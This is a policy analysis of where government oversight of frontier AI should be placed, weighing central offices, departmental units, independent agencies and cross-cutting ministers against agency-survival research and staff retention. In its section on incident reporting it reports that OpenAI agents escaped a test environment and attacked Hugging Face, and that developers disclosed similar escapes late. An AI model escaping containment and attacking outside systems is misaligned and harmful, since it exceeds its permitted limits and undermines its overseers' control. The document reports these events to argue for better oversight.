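# Where in the executive branch oversight of frontier AI risk should sit

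## What has to be placed, and the four places it could go

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. Oversight means government testing of those models, gathering information, setting standards, enforcing rules and responding to emergencies. Legislatures can write the rules, but the executive branch has to do the daily work, and a government has four main places to put it: a small office beside the president or prime minister, a unit inside an existing department, an agency with its own statute, or a minister whose responsibilities span several departments. The choice determines who directs the overseers, who funds them, and how hard it would be for a later government to undo their work.

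The United States, where companies build most of the leading models, had not made that choice by late 2026. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary scheme for examining powerful models before release. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's signals-intelligence arm) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, part of Homeland Security) in charge. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The Commerce Department got only a consulting role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had testing agreements with the main developers. But by October, Commerce was managing the reviews and had handled models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*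 (2026).

Other parts of the government also had a share of the oversight work. In October Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, took on designing a system for developers to report incidents. In Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, the annual defence law, Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set up its own steering committee on advanced AI by April.

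In the CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, Gold found "little consensus on who or what is ultimately responsible". Administration officials told CNN that spreading the work is right for a technology that touches so many industries. The task force may end up agreeing. Scott Kupor, another of its leaders, told Curi that one outcome could be dividing AI regulation among several agencies. Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) that the task force formally adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the clock. The 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

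### What the work consists of

Some regulators do nearly everything themselves. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets the national safety standards. Oversight of frontier AI has six functions, which need rather different things.

Testing means running a model through tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, preferably before release. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues for testing on the grounds that the country should not accept AI outputs on institutional faith when it could have verifiable evidence. Testing needs skilled technical staff, early access to models and, in some cases, secrecy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told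 Gold that only a government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. These needs can conflict. Some officials wanted to route testing through the NSA, which is used to secrecy, but others replied that only CAISI had the right staff and that the NSA's handling rules would complicate the work. Legal power matters less, at least while companies cooperate. Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

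Collecting information and incident reports depends much more on law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and other developers then disclosed a series of similar escapes, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. A government that wants prompt reports can require them, protect those who report, or do both. In November, the US task force discussed protecting banks, energy firms and emergency services that fear legal trouble if they disclose an attack. But the existing protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire the next month. Deciding which office should collect reports is also difficult because companies will disclose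 less to one that also brings cases against them.

Standards set out how to test a model, what safeguards it should have and what a developer should document. Writing them takes technical staff and considerable openness, because companies and outside experts have to read and debate the drafts. CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works by building consensus and is not a regulator, as Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*. In an October letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged NIST and CAISI to speed up this work. They also proposed spreading testing across CAISI, the Energy Department, the national laboratories and qualified outside firms. Secrecy harms standard-setting. The White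 House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release the text, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Gold found companies confused about which models the scheme covered.

Enforcement mainly requires the legal power to demand documents, order a repair, impose a fine or block a release, subject to appeal in court. The US had very few such powers aimed at frontier developers. The June order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or pre-clearance, and its one instruction to prosecutors concerns people who use AI to break into computers. Kupor and other officials argued that ordinary securities law fills much of the gap, since a company that commissions an outside audit and reports the findings to its board takes on serious legal exposure if it then ignores them. They may be right, but relying on securities law would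 still leave enforcement to people whose job is protecting investors.

In an emergency, the most important things are speed, access to the head of government, and a legal power that already exists. For example, in 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at exploiting software flaws, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both Mythos and its public version, Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before the withdrawal, with little effect on the outcome. One part of Commerce had the legal power and another had the technical knowledge, but most of the people who made the decision worked in neither.

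Coordinating departments requires few scientists, but it does require someone who departments believe speaks for the president or prime minister and who can settle disputes between them. The June order's section on frontier models alone names three lead bodies and three more that they must consult. It also matters which agencies are included. The order gives CISA work in most of its provisions, yet the agency was not on the October task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said the group could have trouble dealing with critical infrastructure operators without it.

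### Four placements

The places this work could go differ in five ways: the body's legal basis, who appoints and dismisses its head, where its money comes from, whether it can compel companies, and whether it can direct other departments. The table gives the usual case for each.

| Placement | Legal basis | Head | Money | Power over companies | Power over departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central office | Usually an order or decision of the head of government; sometimes a statute | Head of government appoints and dismisses at will | The centre's small budget, plus borrowed staff | None of its own; it works through departments | Informal, as strong as the head of government's backing |
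| Unit inside a line department | A departmental decision or a statute | Usually the department's head, with or without pressure from above | A line in the department's budget | Whatever the law gives the department and its head delegates | None |
| Independent agency | A statute | Head of government or a minister appoints, often with the legislature's consent; dismissal only for stated causes | Its own appropriation, or fees from the firms it oversees | Whatever the statute grants, often rules, inspections and fines | Little; others may have to consult it |
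| Cross-cutting minister | Appointment by the head of government | Head of government appoints and dismisses at will | Other departments' budgets, unless the minister also runs one | Only the powers of a department the minister runs | Persuasion, cabinet committees and the head of government's backing |

A line department, such as Commerce or Energy, is a ministry with its own budget, staff and programmes under a cabinet member. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are units within line departments. The Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House is a central office established by statute, which is less common for such offices. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is an independent agency. US independent agencies have largely lost removal protection, the rule that their leaders can be removed only for stated causes, such as neglect of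 duty.

A body's place on the organisation chart does not always show who controls it. CAISI is formally two levels down in Commerce, but in April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen head after four days. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to two presidential advisers because of coordination problems with Commerce. By November, officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News. A unit inside a department can therefore become much like a central office without any change in the law, so it is useful to ask who can dismiss a body's head at short notice.

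### Presidents and prime ministers

In a presidential system such as that of the United States, voters elect the president separately from the legislature and for a fixed term, and cabinet members may not sit in Congress. Congress grants powers by statute, often to a particular secretary, and appropriates the money. A president can therefore create a coordinating body quickly, as Trump did with a social media post and later a charter, but cannot give it a power over companies that Congress has not already granted to someone. The closing provisions of the June order reflect this limit by leaving each department's legal authority unchanged and making the order subject to available appropriations.

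A British prime minister works under looser constraints. In a parliamentary system, ministers normally sit in the legislature and stay in office only while they keep its confidence, so they can usually pass a bill. Many changes do not need a bill. In February 2023, Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where UK AISI now sits, by rearranging existing departments. British statutes make this easier because they commonly give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one.

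The same placement therefore means different things in the two systems. In Britain, ministers with cross-cutting roles are ordinary, and a junior minister may hold posts in two departments at once and answer for both in parliament. The US has no such office. Its nearest equivalent is the "czar", an official whom the president asks to coordinate work on a subject. Clayton is one, though his main job is running an intelligence office. The US also has a constitutional dispute about agency independence, over whether Congress may stop a president from dismissing an agency's leaders at all. The British parliament can simply grant independence, though a later majority can remove it. A British government can also move a unit faster than an American one can move a unit that Congress has fixed in statute, but the next British government can move it again just as easily.

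### Present arrangements

The European Union fits neither pattern, since its executive, the European Commission, consists of one commissioner from each member state and answers to the European Parliament. The entries below for the European Union, Japan and South Korea are based on their governing statutes.

| Government | Where the main work sits | Nearest placement | Power over frontier companies | Start of arrangement |
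|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (presidential) | Testing in CAISI; the NSA sets the threshold for review; a White House task force coordinates | Unit in a department plus central office | Voluntary review; export controls in an emergency | June to October 2026 |
| United Kingdom (parliamentary) | UK AISI, whose chief technology officer also advises the prime minister | Unit in a department | None of its own | 2023 |
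| European Union | AI Office, inside the European Commission | Unit in a department | Can demand information, evaluate models and fine developers under the AI Act | Office 2024; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Japan (parliamentary) | AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs; a separate AI Safety Institute | Central office plus a technical unit | Requests and guidance, no fines | 2024 to 2025 |
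| South Korea (presidential) | Ministry of Science and ICT, under the AI Basic Act | Line department | Can investigate, order corrections and impose small fines | January 2026 |
| Canada (parliamentary) | Minister of Artificial Intelligence; AI Safety Institute in the industry department | Cross-cutting minister plus a unit | None specific to frontier AI | 2024 to 2025 |

None of the six has given oversight of frontier AI to an independent agency. Legal power also doesn't match placement very closely. The AI Office and UK AISI hold similar positions on an organization chart, but only the AI Office belongs to a body that can fine a developer.

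### Three tests

Earlier coordinating units and reorganisations provide evidence about whether a body lasts, whether its specialists stay, and whose interests it comes to serve.

A body is durable if its function, staff and authority survive, whether or not its name does. It passes this test if it keeps doing the same work, with comparable staff and the same access to companies, after a change of government or of the minister in charge. CAISI, for example, began as the US AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It kept testing models throughout, but in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments, so its function has survived better than its authority.

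The test for specialists, expertise retention, is whether a body keeps enough skilled people, and enough knowledge of past work, to do its job. To pass, it should be able to fill its posts, including the top one, and keep people long enough that someone who tested the last generation of models is there to test the next. Its records should also let a newcomer repeat an old test. A few resignations can end a whole line of research at a body as small as CAISI, which had about 30 staff in 2026 and in November still had no permanent director.

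Capture is a lasting shift of an overseer's decisions away from the public interest and toward the interests of those it oversees. The third test covers capture and similar shifts toward the host department's mission or what the politicians in charge want to hear. A body passes if it publishes findings that its minister and the companies would rather it withheld, and if its decisions follow the technical evidence even when that evidence is unwelcome.

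The word "lasting" matters because single episodes are very hard to interpret. According to Transformer, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access to Mythos and Fable. That looks like a company getting its way through connections to senior officials, but the reversal may have corrected a mistake. Anthropic said the ban had no basis in technical fact, and Curi lists Bessent and Wiles among those who favoured some oversight. CAISI's evaluation would help decide between the two explanations if outsiders could see it.

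The tests can also conflict. An overseer that never inconveniences the companies or its own minister may last a long time because nobody has much reason to abolish it, so its survival is poor evidence that it did its job.

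## How long government bodies last

A government body has to last to oversee anyone, but its survival may prove little about its work. Its name, its legal mandate and a staff able to do the job can each outlast the others.

In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress targeted several agencies, with very different results. It closed the Bureau of Mines outright, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010, *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*). The National Biological Service lost its separate status, but most of its staff and functions moved to the Geological Survey (Lewis, 2002, *The Politics of Agency Termination*). Congress also abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, but much of its mandate survived because a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining duties.

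An agency can also keep its name but lose part of its mandate. Greasley and Hanretty's *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism* gives the example of Britain's Food Standards Agency after the 2010 election. According to press reports, ministers considered abolishing it. They kept it, but took away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the packet claims. When horse meat later turned up in ready meals, the National Audit Office linked the scandal to those changes. An office can also lose its staff while its mandate remains in law, as happened to the White House pandemic office.

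Most statistical work counts organisations, so it is an imperfect guide to durability. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of federal bodies, and counted a body as ended when the manual listed it as terminated, but not when it was simply renamed or transferred whole. By that rule, CAISI would count as surviving its changes of name, which seems right. But the pandemic office would also count as surviving, and the National Biological Service counts as ended although most of its staff carried on working.

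### American bodies since 1923

Political scientists long believed that government bodies almost never disappear. Herbert Kaufman tested this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) by checking which of the bodies inside US executive departments in 1923 still existed in 1973. Only about 15% had disappeared. But his count left out any body founded after 1923 and closed before 1973, so it missed many short-lived ones.

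Lewis avoided this problem by following every body in the manual that the US government created between 1946 and 1997, apart from advisory, multilateral, educational and research bodies. There were 426, and 251 of them had ended by the close of 1997. (The article gives this as 62%, but the counts make it 59%.)

To compare the two results, we need a hazard rate, which is the chance that a body existing at the start of a year will end during that year. Kaufman's bodies all had the same fifty years in which to fail, and 85% survived. The constant yearly survival rate that leaves 85% after fifty years is the fiftieth root of 0.85, or about 0.997, so the hazard was about 0.3% a year. Lewis's bodies started at different times, so his survival share can't be converted this way. Dividing the 251 endings he observed by the 6,550 years of existence he observed across all the bodies gives a hazard of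 3.8% a year, roughly twelve times Kaufman's.

Lewis then estimated what raised or lowered a body's risk of ending in a given year. Bodies founded by statute had about half the risk of those founded by executive action. The risk rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office at the founding. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, because closing a body usually requires both the president and Congress. A swing from full control by one party to full control by the other increased the risk most, more than tripling it.

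Lewis's later work examined insulation, meaning rules that weaken the president's control over a body. The book *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003) found that bodies outside existing departments, with fixed terms for their heads and limits on how many appointees could come from one party, were less likely to be terminated. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) estimated the size of several of these effects. A body whose budget escaped the normal White House review had close to a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 20% for others. The chance was 35% for bodies with fixed terms and 25% for those without, although that estimate is statistically weak. Commissions without fixed terms or party limits were considerably less likely to last than bodies with a single head.

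A body's risk of being closed also changes with age. The economist Anthony Downs argued that bodies get safer as they age and gain allies. Theories of deliberate design imply the reverse, since the coalition behind a body is strongest at its birth and then breaks up. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected the risk to rise and then fall. In their model, politicians do not know at first whether a new body will be competent and do what they wanted, and they learn from occasional visible failures. Because closing a body is expensive and nearly irreversible, they wait for more evidence, so few closures come in the first year or two. The risk later falls because bodies that survive the next several years have mostly shown that they are sound.

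Their data on 398 US bodies broadly fit this. The risk of termination peaked at around year five and then declined, though other versions of the analysis put the peak as early as year two or as late as year twelve. The evidence for the early rise is weaker than for the later decline, because the difference between the first and fifth years only just reaches the loosest conventional threshold of significance. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the AI bodies that governments set up in 2023 and 2024 are now entering the years when they are most likely to be terminated.

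### Two offices over twelve years

Suppose a president founds one AI office by executive order and Congress founds another by statute. The founders' party holds the White House for four years, loses it for four, and wins it back for four more, so the government changes hands twice.

Carpenter and Lewis separated executive orders from other kinds of executive action, which makes their estimates the best ones to use. By their estimates, a body founded by statute had about 35% of the yearly risk of termination of one founded by executive order, and a president from the other party raised either risk by about 62%. The average risk in their data was 3.7% a year. About half of the years they observed belonged to statutory bodies and under a tenth to bodies founded by executive order. Most of the rest belonged to bodies founded by departmental order, whose risk lay in between. Starting risks of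 about 5.3% for the executive-order office and 1.9% for the statutory one fit all these figures.

| | Founded by executive order | Founded by statute |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk, founders' party in the White House | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Yearly risk, other party in the White House | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Chance of lasting 4 years | 80% | 93% |
| Chance of lasting 8 years | 56% | 82% |
| Chance of lasting 12 years | 45% | 76% |

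The last three rows are calculated by multiplying the yearly chances of survival. The executive-order office has a 0.947 chance of surviving each of the first four years, so its chance of surviving all four is 0.80. Its chance of surviving the next four years, under the other party, is 0.70, which lowers its overall chance to 0.56. After the final four years, the overall chance is 0.45.

The example holds the risk constant within each term, although the risk probably varies with an office's age. It also leaves out Congress, so a full change of party control would endanger both offices more than the example shows, and it counts an office with no staff as surviving. Even the statutory office has roughly a one in four chance of disappearing within twelve years.

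### British ministers and their predecessors' agencies

The evidence is mixed on whether a change of party is even more dangerous for government bodies in Britain, where a government with a majority can easily repeal a statute.

Greasley and Hanretty followed 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008, including regulators, advisory committees and public corporations. They counted mergers and replacements as endings because a new body has to earn its reputation from scratch. The political distance between the founding government and the current one had no significant effect on a body's risk of ending. Regulators lasted longer than bodies whose job was to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty's explanation is that abolishing a regulator damages a government's own credibility, since investors and the public may see the closure as a broken promise. *Agency termination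 in the UK*, a study of the coalition government's mass review of public bodies in 2010, also found no significant effect of political turnover. In that review, advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be marked for abolition or merger.

Individual ministers seem to matter more than parties, at least for bodies closer to them. *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016) studied Britain's executive agencies from 1989 to 2012. These agencies run services such as company registration at some distance from their parent departments, and their number peaked at about 140, according to Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back*. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that drew heavy media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be closed, and the replacements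 performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

UK AISI belongs to neither group, but it looks more like an executive agency than like Ofcom because it sits inside a department and has no statute of its own. If so, a reshuffle could endanger it as much as an election, and good test results would offer little protection. Relying less on government funding may offer some protection. James and colleagues found that agencies that did so were safer, which fits the American finding about budgets that escape White House review.

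### Whether design causes long life

These studies show which kinds of body have lasted, but they do not establish that a strong statute makes a body last, because broad support could produce both the statute and the long life. Legislators rarely write a detailed law for a body that few people want. If an industry or a group of voters cares enough about a body to win it a statute, the same people will probably defend its budget twenty years later, and the body might have lasted nearly as long under an executive order.

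In the 2004 article, Lewis tried to address this problem by controlling for what each body did, such as regulating or judging disputes, and for whether different parties held the White House and Congress when it began. He also tried controlling for the size of the majority and the year of founding. The results held. But he acknowledged that an ideal control would measure how much support a body had among the people it served, and he had no such measure.

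He also argued from fixed terms and party limits, which do almost nothing to make a body harder to abolish. If bodies with these rules still live longer, he reasoned, it must be because the rules keep their decisions close to what Congress wants, giving Congress less reason to close them. That is plausible, but he assumed the link to Congress's preferences without measuring it. Congress may also save such rules for the bodies it already values most, which would produce the same pattern.

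Boin and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by studying 63 bodies that the US government created between 1933 and 1936, in Franklin Roosevelt's first term. All began under the same president, party and economic crisis, which removes many of the differences in the political circumstances of their founding. Only 16 still existed in 2007. On average, the bodies founded by law lasted 37 years and those founded by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5. After they adjusted for other features, though, neither way of founding a body had a statistically significant effect on how long it lasted.

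That is weak evidence against statutes, because only eight of the bodies were founded by order. In the adjusted estimates, a statutory body's yearly risk of ending is still about two thirds that of a body founded by order, but these estimates are too imprecise to rely on heavily. Bodies outside any existing department were at higher risk for the first five or six years and at lower risk afterwards. In the fullest version of the model, bodies close to the president were at lower risk for about four years and at higher risk after that. Democratic presidents and Congresses closed 83% of the bodies that ended, so hostile successors were not the main reason bodies closed.

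A body created by statute must be somewhat harder to end than one created by executive order, even if both have the same support. A president can revoke an order alone, and the White House eliminated its cyber coordinator's post in 2018 without a vote in Congress. Ending a statutory body normally requires Congress to pass a law, or at least to refuse to fund it. But a statute doesn't protect a body from opponents who have the votes in Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was about as well insulated from presidents as a body can be, because it sat in the legislative branch and outside the president's budget review. Congress closed it in 1995. Carpenter and Lewis recount that many Republicans had come to resent its work on subjects, such as health care, that they thought lay outside its charter.

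The gap between 45% and 76% in the example therefore probably overstates the effect of a statute alone. An AI office whose law passed on a narrow party-line vote would have less support than the average statutory body, so its chances probably lie between the two figures.

### When a body should end

Long life has drawbacks, and they may be greater in a field that changes as quickly as AI. The federal helium programme, which began in the 1920s to supply airships, was still running in the 1990s. If a statute listed the exact tests an AI body had to run, the body could become obsolete much faster, but its budget and legal protection could keep it in place and make a better successor harder to set up.

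Insulated bodies also accumulate, which can fragment policy. As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman argued for giving the independent Interstate Commerce Commission control of the nation's waterways, so that transport would not become a "political football". As president a decade later, he complained that such choices had fragmented transport policy, and he came to support a single department, Lewis writes. Boin and colleagues add that a body that faces no threat of closure has less reason to adapt. They suggest designing bodies to be flexible instead of trying to make them permanent, though their study did not test whether flexible bodies last longer.

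One option is to give the body a lasting mandate but require that it be reconsidered. A sunset clause ends the body on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires an assessment by a set date, but the body continues unless someone acts on the findings.

The evidence on sunset clauses is thin and rather discouraging. Eleven of the 63 New Deal bodies had one. They lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Boin and colleagues adjusted for other features. Some bodies outlived their end dates. Critics may have accepted a body at its founding because of the clause, then left it alone because they expected it to close anyway. Lewis found that bodies meant to be temporary had nearly four times the yearly risk of being closed that others had. But that group included bodies with a job that could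 be finished, such as the Resolution Trust Corporation, which sold off the assets of failed savings banks. Testing frontier models has no obvious end, so the New Deal result is probably the better guide.

A sunset clause can also end something useful because legislators are busy or deadlocked, a danger the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act faced in late 2026.

Review clauses avoid that danger because inaction leaves the body in place. Reviews can also lead to sensible closures. Britain's Apple and Pear Research Council closed in 2003 after a critical review, as the industry it served was shrinking. Greasley and Hanretty describe how the government moved its work to the Horticultural Development Council. But a review helps only if its findings affect the decision, and they may not, since ministers closed British executive agencies without much regard to performance. Publishing the review,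 and having someone other than the minister write it, would at least make it harder to disguise a decision that ignored the findings.

A review in year five would come at about the age when American government bodies were most likely to close, and would give opponents a scheduled chance to close the oversight body. Specialists with other job offers may not wait to find out whether it will be renewed. It would be safer to review the body's tests and thresholds often and its existence rarely.

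## Whether specialists stay

AI companies want to hire most of the people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and they pay far more than the government does. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the pay cap that covers most US federal workers, which was about $195,000 in 2025, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. A new PhD who chooses the government could therefore give up roughly $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher nearly $800,000.

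Government hiring is also slow. An ordinary federal appointment takes around a hundred days, and a good candidate may have accepted another offer by then. Security clearances add to the delay. Much model testing requires no classified information, but testers need permission to see a particular secret before they can check whether a model could leak it. Clearances generally require US citizenship, which excludes many researchers in a field that draws heavily on immigrants.

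When a specialist leaves, the unit loses some of what that person knew. Written records can preserve a test's questions and scores, but they are less likely to include why the team distrusted one result, or whom to call at a company when access to a model fails. In a unit as small as CAISI, only one person may know these things, and an equally able replacement from industry could need months to learn them.

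### How CAISI and UK AISI recruit and pay

CAISI hires under NIST's rules. NIST has its own pay bands and can reward good performance more freely than most agencies, but the general federal pay ceiling still applies.

UK AISI could pay technical staff much more than the rest of its department without changing the department's pay scale, because it added a special allowance for technical talent to a normal civil service salary. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered these staff between about £65,000 and £145,000, and the allowance made up more than half of the pay at the top level. Transformer reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff in mid-2026. A higher limit on pay can't explain that difference, because £145,000 was only about $190,000, close to the American ceiling. But the same offer is more attractive in London, where salaries are lower than in San Francisco, and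 UK AISI's much larger budget paid for more posts.

Work at UK AISI may also be more rewarding than work at CAISI, because people who join can expect to see companies use their results. OpenAI's published safety document for GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has still attracted people who could earn far more elsewhere, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

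Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would expand CAISI to 80 to 150 technical staff. It recommends direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the usual competition for a post, along with higher pay scales for senior scientists and bonuses for those who stay. These measures would speed up hiring and narrow the pay gap for junior staff, but pay would still be far below that of a company offering five times the cap.

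### Why officials invest in expertise

If government can't match the pay, it has to offer something else, and Gailmard and Patty (2007) explain what that might be in *Slackers and Zealots*. Learning a policy area and the workings of an agency takes effort, and much of the knowledge is worth less elsewhere. Officials who make that effort could then lose their jobs or see their knowledge used for a policy they oppose. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which people avoid an investment because someone else could later deprive them of the return.

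Gailmard and Patty model it as a two-period game between a legislature and an official. The outcome of a policy is *y* = *x* + *ω*, where *x* is what the official does and *ω* is everything else that affects the result. An official who has invested in expertise learns *ω* before choosing *x*, while anyone else has to guess. The legislature sets the official's discretion, *D*, which allows any *x* between −*D* and *D*. Gailmard and Patty call officials who care about the outcome zealots, and those who care only about material rewards slackers. The legislature cannot see which type it has hired, but it can see who has become an expert and give that person more discretion in the second period. An official who wants to stay keeps the job with probability *p*, which represents job security.

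Suppose the outcome is the official's choice *x* plus *ω*, which will turn out to be either 3 or −3. The legislature wants an outcome of 0, and a zealot wants 1. If an official without expertise chooses *x* = 0, the outcome is 3 too high or 3 too low for the legislature. Now suppose an expert zealot has a discretion of 3, and so can choose any *x* from −3 to 3. When *ω* is 3, the zealot chooses −2 and gets the preferred outcome of 1. When *ω* is −3, the zealot's best available choice is 3, and the outcome is 0. The legislature never misses its target by more than 1, and the zealot is rewarded for learning the subject by sometimes getting a preferred policy.

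Slackers do not value that reward, so they never invest in expertise. In the model's equilibria, either nobody becomes an expert and nobody stays long, or only zealots become experts and they make a career of it. The second result requires both discretion and secure jobs. It also means that a government cannot have neutral experts, because the people willing to learn the subject will have views about it and will use their discretion to act on them.

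Gailmard and Patty's premise that expertise loses value when an official leaves government is mostly wrong for AI specialists, since the ability to probe a model for weaknesses is worth more outside government than inside. They say their results need only part of an official's expertise to lose value, and some of a specialist's does, such as knowledge of classified threats or of how to get a warning to the right official. But people already have good reason to acquire general AI skills, so the government's harder problem is keeping specialists.

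Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Public Sector Personnel Economics*, extended the model to agencies whose staff can sell their expertise elsewhere. In these agencies, slackers also invest in expertise, then win promotion and leave, while zealots stay if the pay for managers is high enough. The paper compares two bureaus of the US Treasury as an illustration. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners learn skills that banks will pay for, lost 8.7% of its staff in 2011, compared with 4.6% at the office that manages the public debt. Many departures from the bank regulator came in the first ten years of service, around the time when examiners take a demanding professional exam that shows banks what they can do. Long-serving staff earned more at the bank regulator, where 38% of those with 20 to 25 years' service made over $150,000, against 8% at the debt office.

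Two bureaus in a single year are too small a sample to test the theory, but CAISI clearly resembles the bank regulator more than the debt office, and its staff get much larger outside offers than bank examiners do. It should expect many people to leave after a few years and concentrate its best pay on the senior staff it most needs to keep.

In both models, leaving government means choosing money over policy, but in AI it often doesn't. A researcher who cares about dangerous AI systems can work on them at Anthropic or OpenAI, perhaps with more influence and certainly with more computing power. So an oversight body may lose its zealots as well as its slackers. AI knowledge also goes out of date quickly, which makes a promise of thirty years' employment less valuable than it was to the career officials Gailmard and Patty had in mind.

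The models are correct that influence can partly replace salary, but CAISI has had little influence to offer and can no longer even publish its assessments. Cameron and colleagues also found that officials in their model put less effort into policy and acquire less expertise when political appointees interfere more.

Jobs at NIST have not been very secure either. In early 2025 the Trump administration dismissed probationary employees across the government, most of them in their first year or two in a post, and offered many others pay to resign. NIST dismissed about 70 probationary staff that March and lost more through the resignation offer. Probationary staff are the easiest to remove because they have few rights of appeal, and CAISI was unusually exposed because it had done most of its hiring in the previous year or so. The White House's removal of its new director can only have added to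 candidates' doubts. Transformer suggests that a statute could help CAISI recruit by making it more stable, but this alone would not protect individual new employees from dismissal.

### What reorganisation does to staff

An oversight unit that moves to a more suitable agency may lose some of the specialists who make it valuable. *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* (2010), written by Anne White and Patrick Dunleavy for the Institute for Government, studied changes to British government departments between 1979 and 2009, drawing on interviews with 34 senior officials, outside experts and academics. It estimated costs for four new departments, from about £15 million for a small policy department to £173 million for the Department for Work and Pensions, created in 2001. Officials reported resistance from staff in 81% of the reorganisations. New departments took at least two years to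 settle and three or more to start producing the expected benefits. Haste made matters worse, as when the team setting up the Department of Energy and Climate Change had one night to prepare.

In the Institute for Government's *Creating and dismantling government departments* (2019), Tim Durrant and Gemma Tetlow again put the direct cost of setting up a department at £15 million or more, and added up to £34 million for lost productivity. *IfG reveals £15m cost of setting up new departments* (Johnstone, 2019) explains that the second figure assumes a fifth of staff lose a fifth of their productivity for ten months. That is about 3% of the department's work for a year (0.2 × 0.2 × 10/12). Durrant and Tetlow call this assumption conservative, but Whitehall kept no systematic records of what its reorganisations cost. The 2010 estimates also leave out the loss of institutional memory, which would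 probably do the most damage to a small technical body.

Creating the Department for Work and Pensions cost so much mainly because it merged two workforces on different pay, and raising the lower salaries to match cost £140 million. An AI unit with special allowances would bring the same problem into any merger. Its new colleagues would want similar pay, and if the department removed the allowance to avoid conflict, the specialists would have less reason to stay. Yet the pensions merger also became one of the more successful reorganisations. Officials had compared options and run local trials before the 2001 election, and although Tony Blair chose a different option from the one they recommended, his choice still benefited from their work.

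Some new departments lose people quickly even without a merger. The Department for Exiting the European Union, which Britain created in 2016 to manage Brexit, lost 125 people in its first 14 months and still had 482, according to the International Business Times' *Brexit chaos continues as 20% of government department employees leave*. Its job was temporary, though, so its staff had less reason to stay than a permanent regulator's would.

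The best American figures on whether specialists stay come from reorganisations that moved staff to another city. In August 2018 the US Agriculture Department announced that it would move the Economic Research Service, which employs mostly economists, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which awards research grants, out of Washington. The department chose Kansas City the following June, and staff had about four months to decide whether to go. One of the department's stated aims was to attract and keep highly qualified people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, tracked the results in *Agency Relocations* (2022).

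| Permanent full-time staff | Economic Research Service | National Institute of Food and Agriculture |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 273 | 288 |
| Estimated departures in the following year | 121 | 157 |
| September 2020 | 193 | 183 |
| September 2021 | 246 | 246 |
| With over two years' service there, September 2018 | 229 | 236 |
| With over two years' service there, September 2021 | 83 | 51 |

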